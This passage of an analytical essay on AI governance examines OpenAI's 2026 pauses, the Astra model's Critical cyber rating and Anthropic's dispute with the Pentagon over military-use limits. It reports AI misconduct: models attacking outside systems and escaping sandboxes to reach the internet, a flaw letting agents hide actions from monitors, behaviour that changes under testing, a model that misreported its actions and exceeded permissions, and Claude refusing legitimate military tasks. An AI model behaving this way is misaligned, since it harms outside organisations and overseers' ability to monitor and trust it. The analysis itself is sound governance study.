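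The halt resembles Anthropic's old promise, but OpenAI had not written the standard that would end the halt. Its framework lists the security practices required for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the document as too vague about how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

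Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and may act without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process. Employees can report violations, and OpenAI promises to correct them, but the framework specifies no penalty.

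OpenAI also wrote an escape clause that lets it lower its required safeguards if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, whereas Anthropic's October 2024 clause also applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

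Those conditions make the clause hard to use, but the framework also has an easier way to take rivals' conduct into account. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. A reckless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards seem sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause or admitting anything. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, the model that tested the framework.

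### Astra approaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

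Other work on Astra continued. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some training and evaluation met the requirements, but a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face breach had also covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

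OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also said in the announcement that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests that tried to get around its safeguards to obtain forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though a model may behave better when it detects a test. In guidelines published four weeks later, OpenAI recommended tracking whether models detect that they are being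 tested.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. For everyone else, automatic monitors would stop suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. OpenAI acknowledged that they could also interrupt defensive work. It accepted these false alarms in advance, which is easier when a mistake interrupts a task than when it halts a company.

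### How OpenAI read its halt rule

Whether OpenAI followed the framework depends on when the halt rule applied. The rule concerns models that are Critical, and OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical only on 1 September, when it also announced that it considered the safeguards good enough. If the rule applies only after a formal classification, OpenAI never had to halt.

Another passage covers models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, and requires additional safeguards during their development. OpenAI introduced these on 7 August, and can fairly claim to have followed that passage. But Astra may well have been Critical for much of the 25 days between the two announcements, while OpenAI continued some of Astra's training and was still deciding what protections a Critical model needed. The rule for Critical models was to halt until a standard existed, but in practice OpenAI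 slowed down while writing one.

*Path to Astra* identifies two dangers that the safeguards must cover, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and reports test results. It gives no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80 percent would also have been enough. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios. It does not appear to have published the new version before designating Astra, although it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

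OpenAI has a second written policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it ties to Californian and European law. The framework covers released models and, for the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, some internal use. But in its August and September announcements about Astra, OpenAI relied only on the Preparedness Framework.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a different weakness. OpenAI's framework concentrated on what models might do after release or at the Critical level, but the damage came from testing less capable models. Astra was not involved, so the models responsible were all below the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt. They were taking a cyber evaluation, the kind of test OpenAI uses to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. The framework calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, so that the test measures the model's full abilities. OpenAI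 believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach.

OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the breach that, in hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response. It had recently handled another warning more cautiously. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The pause caused little disruption because only a limited group inside the company was using the model.

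### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and internal use of its most capable models. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it then set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and they found ways to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

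This pause was the strongest measure OpenAI took that year, and it appears to have been discretionary, since no known OpenAI rule required a pause this broad. The company's thirty-minute rule for top-priority alerts applied to the suspicious activity itself, whereas the pause also covered models that had done nothing suspicious.

The second pause also cast doubt on the August restart. OpenAI had resumed its largest run on 28 August because it believed it had met its new security requirements. About 23 days later another model reached the internet, and the attacks staged during the second pause uncovered more weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses may have appeared after August, but probably not all of them did.

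Outside reviewers had already found part of the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

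In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model from those in the training pause. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done. She said it also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

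OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the cancellation was the normal course of business, because users would not have been well served. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited it as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards. Both explanations can be true, but a developer gives up less by withholding a product customers would dislike than one they would love, so the cancellation is only modest evidence that OpenAI would withhold a popular product for safety.

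### What Anthropic did

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026 and paused some of its higher-risk training. Its scaling policy still included a promise to delay, but that promise probably does not explain either step, because it depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors and does not mention incidents.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later slowed down again, delaying pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. Pre-training is the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

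When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi urged Anthropic to reciprocate by releasing no new top model until the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its own or someone caught up. Anthropic would have given up little by doing this while it was ahead, and it would have shown OpenAI that a competitor could respond to restraint in kind. Nothing in Anthropic's stated reason for its delay suggests that it adopted the idea.

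| When | What the company stopped | Known written rule requiring it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2026 | Internal access to OpenAI's model for long tasks | None | Until OpenAI restored limited access |
| After the July breach | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | None | Two weeks |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Extra safeguards for models forecast to be Critical | Varied by workload |
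| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned training run | Possibly the same | OpenAI gave no start date |
| September | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | None | 11 days |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None cited at the time | Permanent for that version |
| Summer | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | None | Varied |
| Autumn | Anthropic's pre-training of new advanced models | None | Six weeks |

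OpenAI's announcements don't name the people who ordered its pauses. Under the framework, the final decision was Altman's or his delegate's.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI began writing stricter rules while the September pause was still in force. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

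According to 卜's summary in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team that wants to train a model must first explain how it will prevent bad behaviour during training, contain the model and monitor it. Someone outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

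This reverses the Preparedness Framework, under which the advisory group cannot block anything. Suppose that each of three reviewers would stop an unsafe run half the time. If they judge independently, at least one will stop it 87.5 percent of the time. If each would also wrongly stop a safe run 10 percent of the time, the same independence means the company loses 27 percent of its safe runs. But three executives who read the same documents and answer to the same chief executive won't judge independently. If they always agreed, their vetoes would stop no more unsafe runs than a single reviewer's.

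Under the new guidelines, a run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The thirty-minute rule of August relied on staff to pause the activity, so a run could continue if they were asleep, busy or reluctant to act. A false alarm would waste some computing time, which makes this one of the least brittle rules OpenAI has written. A separate plan would pause every affected run if someone discovered a flaw that undermined its safety case.

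The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these rules cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI described them as practices it was still putting into effect and expected to revise. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, but it says only that the advisory group "may" review its determinations.

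*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building anything beyond the next threshold. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. InfoCom adds that OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

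The proposal would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so nobody else can check them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain mutual restraint because each soon sees what the other is doing, but a rival could not reliably monitor OpenAI through perplexity as the company now reports it.

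### Real pauses, but after the harm

The record offers some support for discretion. Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months and is not known to have led to a pause. Between July and the end of September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped important training and cancelled a model, mostly without a rule that required it. The second pause was broader than a cautious lawyer would have thought any of OpenAI's published policies required, and it uncovered serious flaws.

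Still, the comparison makes discretion look better than it should. Models were less capable for most of the time Anthropic's pledge was in force, so there was less reason to stop. Rules also partly shaped OpenAI's choices. The Critical threshold gave its staff something definite to test for, and its public warning of 7 August used the framework's terms. The framework seems to have influenced when OpenAI raised the alarm, though it had little effect on how long any pause lasted.

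A public accident also makes pausing easier. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI faced greater scrutiny and had obvious defects to repair, so continuing as before would itself have hurt the company. Time inconsistency does the most harm when the danger is still a forecast and the loss from stopping is certain. OpenAI was closer to that situation with Astra in August, when it slowed down, kept some of the work going and released the model within weeks.

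The main arguments against discretion concern the timing of the July pause and who judged the restart. The pause came after OpenAI's models had attacked other organisations, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company could survive this harm and learn from it. If the first serious failure were irreversible, pausing afterwards would be useless, and only a trigger that fired on earlier signs could help.

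The pauses were also short, but eleven days is long enough if the repairs work, and a fixed six-month pause could have wasted five months. The bigger problem is that OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough, and its August decision turned out badly. A rule could leave the length of a pause open and require an outside evaluator to confirm the fixes before training resumes. If OpenAI had needed METR and Redwood to verify the patches for the flaws METR and Redwood had found, it would have waited at least three more weeks after 1 October, unless the reviewers had worked faster because the restart depended on them.

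## Anthropic's limits on military use under government pressure

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's promise to pause lapsed, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to lift two limits on how the military could use its AI model Claude. Anthropic refused. The government then tried to shut it out of federal and military work, and the two sides were still in court in November.

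### Two limits and an ultimatum

Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

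The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two limits. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

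At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

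Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Formal notices under two statutes followed on 4 March.

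### What the legal tools can do

A supply-chain designation excludes a supplier but can't override its terms, so the government can escape the supplier's limits only by giving up the product. The threat of designation pressures the supplier by making the limits more expensive to keep. The Defense Production Act would instead force the company to remain a supplier.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. Hegseth never used it against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it could remove the company's limits on military use. Federal regulations let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were established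 terms. Even so, the government could have defended an order for the existing model without the contractual limits more easily than an order to retrain it, because retraining would have meant supplying a product Anthropic didn't sell.

| Legal tool | What the government must show | Effect on the supplier's limits | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10 | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system | Leaves them in place but excludes the supplier | The California court struck down the designation |
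| Section 4713 of Title 41 | Any person might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" covered technology | The same | An appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |
| Defense Production Act | National defence requires the order | Might remove contractual limits | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |

### Why two courts disagreed

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it, and Anthropic can't view, alter or shut down Claude once it is deployed. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

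Congress requires a secretary who uses this power to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell it which ones he considered. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss any. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. This meant that one side of a contract dispute judged whether the trigger for an exceptional power had occurred. Michael dated the assessment 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth announced the result.

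On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but found that the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse national security tasks.

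Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to a deployed model. The majority treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless, and found that Hegseth had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissenting view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

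On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At that point, the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, but Lin's injunction blocked the wider ban.

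### The government's case

The Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. A serious democratic argument supports this position. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, and courts and Congress can restrain one, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Phrases such as "mass surveillance" also need interpreting, and a commander under attack can't wait for the Pentagon's and Anthropic's lawyers to agree on what they mean.

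Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of something mission-critical reserves control over lawful military uses.

The Pentagon had some evidence of that uncertainty. Michael said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. Such an escape clause could have made the limits less brittle. But Anthropic would have decided whether to grant the exception, possibly in the middle of an operation. Michael described this as an "approval role" in military decisions.

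He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use, and nothing in the court record shows that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it. Claude's occasional refusals of legitimate work are better evidence for the government. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that the appellate record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. A model can refuse work at a critical moment even if its supplier has no wish to interfere.

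Yet the Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, WFMD reported. If he was right, the limits blocked nothing the Pentagon then planned. The Pentagon was defending its freedom to change its plans and the principle that suppliers don't set conditions on lawful use.

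### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully gives Americans too little protection. It added that Claude might collect more information about them than its user intended.

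Amodei told the Pentagon that these proposals were based on knowledge of how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing its military expertise. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Those offers are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim that Anthropic's true objective was to seize a veto over military operations, since Anthropic would give up any such veto by leaving.

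The reason for the limit on weapons will no longer hold if Claude becomes reliable enough to control them. A limit kept after that would be brittle, perhaps dangerously so if an enemy attacks faster than people can respond. An agreed test of reliability, with an outside judge, would let the limit expire when Claude passed instead of under government pressure. The argument against surveillance does not depend on Claude's faults, and it gets stronger as models become able to monitor more people more thoroughly.

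Anthropic also had a reason to refuse that did not depend on either use. Giving in once would have shown every later government that it could cancel a limit by threatening the supplier, and a limit that can be cancelled that way binds only customers who never wanted to cross it. Both sides were therefore defending a precedent, so they cared more about the contract's wording than any operation planned at the time would justify.

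This resembles the impasse that Crawford modelled, in which two bargainers commit themselves to incompatible demands. Hegseth had publicly ordered that every contract include the disputed clause, and Amodei had publicly called for bright red lines. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin took the email as evidence that the designation was a pretext. The email also suggests that wording acceptable to both sides may have existed, but that their public positions had made it hard for either to sign.

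### What the refusal cost and what others learned

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about the relationship. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

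The actual loss was probably much smaller, because Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott on 26 March. The government cited the company's growing revenue and valuation as evidence that it had suffered little. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, describing Anthropic's side of the balance as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore continue removing Claude.

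How much the refusal adds to the limits' credibility depends on the loss that Anthropic expected when it refused. It had heard both threats and could not know how courts would respond. A company that had written the limits for show would probably have dropped them. Anthropic may also have feared that giving way would drive off staff and customers who had chosen it for its stance on safety. In that case, the refusal shows that Anthropic was constrained by this fear rather than that it was sincere, but either is good enough for someone relying on the limits.

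The evidence covers only those two limits. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions in the same negotiations without facing an ultimatum, so the evidence doesn't show that the rest of its usage policy would survive pressure from a large customer.

Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for refusing, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier that expects to be punished for keeping a limit has a reason not to write one. Public refusals would then be rare because few companies would have limits to enforce.

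### When the customer can change supplier

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and preserved human responsibility for the use of force. But it permitted all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law and policy to define those limits. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a rival, but the difference he pointed to is real. A limit that follows the law loosens whenever the law does, and Anthropic worried that the law on surveillance was already too loose. Hegseth's instruction of 9 January applied to every AI contract, so the department presumably expected the same clause from its other suppliers.

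Anthropic's limits apply only to users of Claude, so they don't stop the Pentagon from doing the same things with another model. In her March ruling, quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), Judge Lin observed that the department "could just stop using Claude". The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons apply whichever model it buys, though it can rewrite them. A single supplier can only delay a customer, who must find, test and install a substitute. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

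A delay of that length matters little in peacetime planning, but in a sudden war it could outlast the crisis. A supplier's limit therefore has the most force in the situation that worries the government. Even then, Anthropic's limits had mostly legal force. The company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so officials could have used Claude for a prohibited purpose without Anthropic finding out. Unless Claude itself refused, only their respect for the contract could have stopped them.

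Training a model to refuse is a stronger commitment, because it works even when the supplier isn't watching. It is a weaker form of the foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest proposed. But the D.C. Circuit's majority counted built-in restrictions as part of the risk. If that reading survives, the more reliably a supplier builds its limits into a product, the stronger the government's legal case for excluding it.

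Suppliers have some protection when their product is hard to replace. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model. The government had called Anthropic a danger but was still willing to deal with the company to get a product it wanted. This protection lasts only until a rival offers an equally good product with fewer conditions.

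### Why Anthropic kept these limits and dropped the pause

Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause partly by pointing to its competitors. The same argument applied at least as well to the military limits, since Hegseth had told Amodei in person that other suppliers would take the work, but Anthropic rejected it in that case. Competition alone therefore can't explain why Anthropic kept one promise and dropped the other in the same week.

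One difference between the promises is how much Anthropic could have lost by keeping them. Losing the Pentagon and its contractors as customers would have cost it several billion dollars in a year, but it would have kept its other customers and continued to develop new models. A pause had no fixed end, and Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers, on which all its revenue depends.

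The military limits were also easier to apply than a pause. They prohibit two named uses, and Anthropic could keep them by declining to sign a new contract. The company would have known whether it had accepted Hegseth's terms. A pause would have required it to stop work already under way, and the trigger for a pause depended on ambiguous tests.

How each promise could end also mattered. Anthropic's board could replace the scaling policy when it chose, with a long explanation and before any trigger had been met. The military limits could end only if Anthropic gave in to a named opponent by a public deadline, in front of its own staff. Hegseth's ultimatum probably made giving in more damaging to Anthropic's reputation than agreeing to a private request would have been. His department had already obtained most of what it wanted by asking privately.

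## Whether law should authorise emergency action in advance

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic at three days' notice because Congress had years earlier passed the statutes he relied on. Constitutional lawyers have long disagreed about whether legislatures should grant such powers before an emergency, and American scholars resumed the debate after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Some wanted to write limited powers into law in advance. Others doubted that statutes do much to restrain a government in a crisis, or preferred to keep certain acts illegal and afterwards judge the officials who committed them.

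### Powers that expire unless more legislators renew them

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) expects terrorist attacks to recur and fears that after each one, frightened legislators will pass repressive laws that outlast the panic. He doesn't think an absolute defence of civil liberties would prevent this. If respecting every right ruled out an effective response to an attack, politicians would set those rights aside and win applause for it, so an absolute ban on infringing them would not be credible.

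He would instead let the government detain suspects for 45 to 60 days without the evidence that criminal law normally requires, and compensate those who turned out to be innocent. The executive could begin an emergency alone, but only for a week, or two if the legislature wasn't sitting. A simple majority of legislators could then extend it for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. In a chamber of 100 where everyone votes, it would take 50 opponents to end the emergency at the first vote, but only 21 from the fourth vote on.

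Ackerman expects that a president who knows these votes are coming will use the power cautiously. The rising threshold also helps legislators who are afraid of looking weak, because they can vote for the emergency twice, while the public is frightened, and against it the third time.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows how long an emergency can last when it continues by default. The Act requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending a declared emergency, but by 2004 neither had ever done so. Presidents can renew an emergency every year, and in November 2001 George W. Bush renewed one concerning Iran that was already 22 years old. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress needs enough votes to override a veto, or 67 in a chamber of 100, whereas 21 would eventually be enough under Ackerman's rule.

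The same history is a reason to doubt that a legislature would adopt Ackerman's rule. In 1975, Congress rejected an amendment that would have required its approval for any emergency lasting longer than thirty days. Ackerman also takes seriously the objection that officials who have emergency powers will use them in moderate crises.

He keeps one ban absolute, on torture. He argues that judges with the power to permit it in extreme cases would panic like everyone else, so the law should forbid it entirely and let lawyers visit detainees regularly to check that officials comply. He therefore does trust an absolute rule when people outside the security services can see whether officials are following it.

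### Trust that a statute can't supply

Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, worry that voters won't trust a president who deserves it. A president who wants power for its own sake will give the same reasons as one who wants to protect the public. Voters can't tell them apart, so they may refuse powers they would gladly have given to a president they knew to be public-spirited.

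A legal limit adds little credibility if nobody can tell whether the executive is obeying it. Congress is supposed to monitor the president, but Posner and Vermeule argue that it lacks the secret information it would need, that its members gain little individually from the work, and that those in the president's party have reason not to look closely. When they wrote, Congress had about 30,000 staff to oversee 2.6 million civilian employees of the executive branch and almost 1.4 million active members of the armed forces.

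Their remedy is for presidents to bind themselves in ways that would burden a dishonest president more than an honest one. Franklin Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans in charge of the army and navy departments, where they could expose him if his war strategy strayed too far from the public interest. Harry Truman gave a leading Republican senator, Arthur Vandenberg, influence over foreign policy in return for support. A president could also appoint independent commissions, publish more about how decisions are made, or accept strict liability for abuses. All of these measures reduce the president's control over policy.

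The 2007 article claims only that Congress's oversight of the executive has a gap, which widens in emergencies. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule went further, arguing that politics constrains a modern president far more than law does. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of the book, begins at the White House on 25 September 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis. Four days later the House of Representatives voted down the administration's bank rescue bill, and the Treasury had to wait for Congress to pass a revised one. This counts against the stronger claim, because law can bind an executive that needs new money, even if it can't bind one that already has the soldiers and equipment it wants to use.

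### Breaking the law openly and answering for it

Gross (2003) argues in *Chaos and Rules* that some emergency measures should remain illegal. An official who sees no other way to prevent a catastrophe may break the law, but must say so openly. The public then decides whether to approve the act or hold the official liable. Gross sees the official's uncertainty about that decision as an advantage because it makes breaking the law riskier.

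Suppose an official faces a penalty of 20 for breaking the law, but sees a 40 percent chance that the public will approve of what she did and spare her. Her expected penalty is 12. The laboratory's escape clause in the earlier example also carried a penalty, but one fixed in advance. Gross leaves the penalty to people who will know how the emergency turned out. They can take into account facts that no legislature foresaw, though they may also reward an official who was merely lucky.

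The official's expected penalty is also likely to fall when the public is most afraid. If she thinks the chance of approval is 90 percent, her expected penalty is only 2. Ackerman raises a similar but darker objection to Gross, that officials who have come to see lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up hysteria so that they can continue.

Gross would reply that legalising extreme measures does more lasting damage, because a court that approves one creates a precedent. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, the policy that led to their internment. The Court did not repudiate the decision until 2018.

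| Position | Why others would believe the rule | When officials would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | It permits an effective response, and the power ends unless legislators renew it | When it rules out any effective response |
| Posner and Vermeule | The executive has given some control to people who could expose it | When they think it necessary and expect to keep the public's trust |
| Gross | Anyone who breaks it takes a personal risk | Rarely and openly, when they think the danger justifies the risk |

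### Germany's law for shooting down an airliner

In January 2003, a man hijacked a light aircraft and circled over Frankfurt. With that incident and the attacks of 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act, published as the *Act on the Reorganisation of Aviation Security Tasks* (2005). Most of it covers routine matters such as background checks and prohibited items, but section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft, including an airliner full of passengers.

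The armed forces could shoot down the aircraft only if the circumstances indicated that someone intended to use it to kill people, and only if there was no other way to avert the danger. They first had to check the situation and try to warn or divert the aircraft. The defence minister then decided whether to use this pre-authorisation.

Germany's president signed the act but called for the Federal Constitutional Court to review section 14(3). Six people brought a complaint before anyone had used the power. The judges heard it because they accepted that the complainants flew often enough to be at risk and could not reasonably be expected to wait until they were victims.

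### Why the court struck the provision down

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared section 14(3) void thirteen months after the act was published. It gave two reasons, each enough to invalidate at least part of the section.

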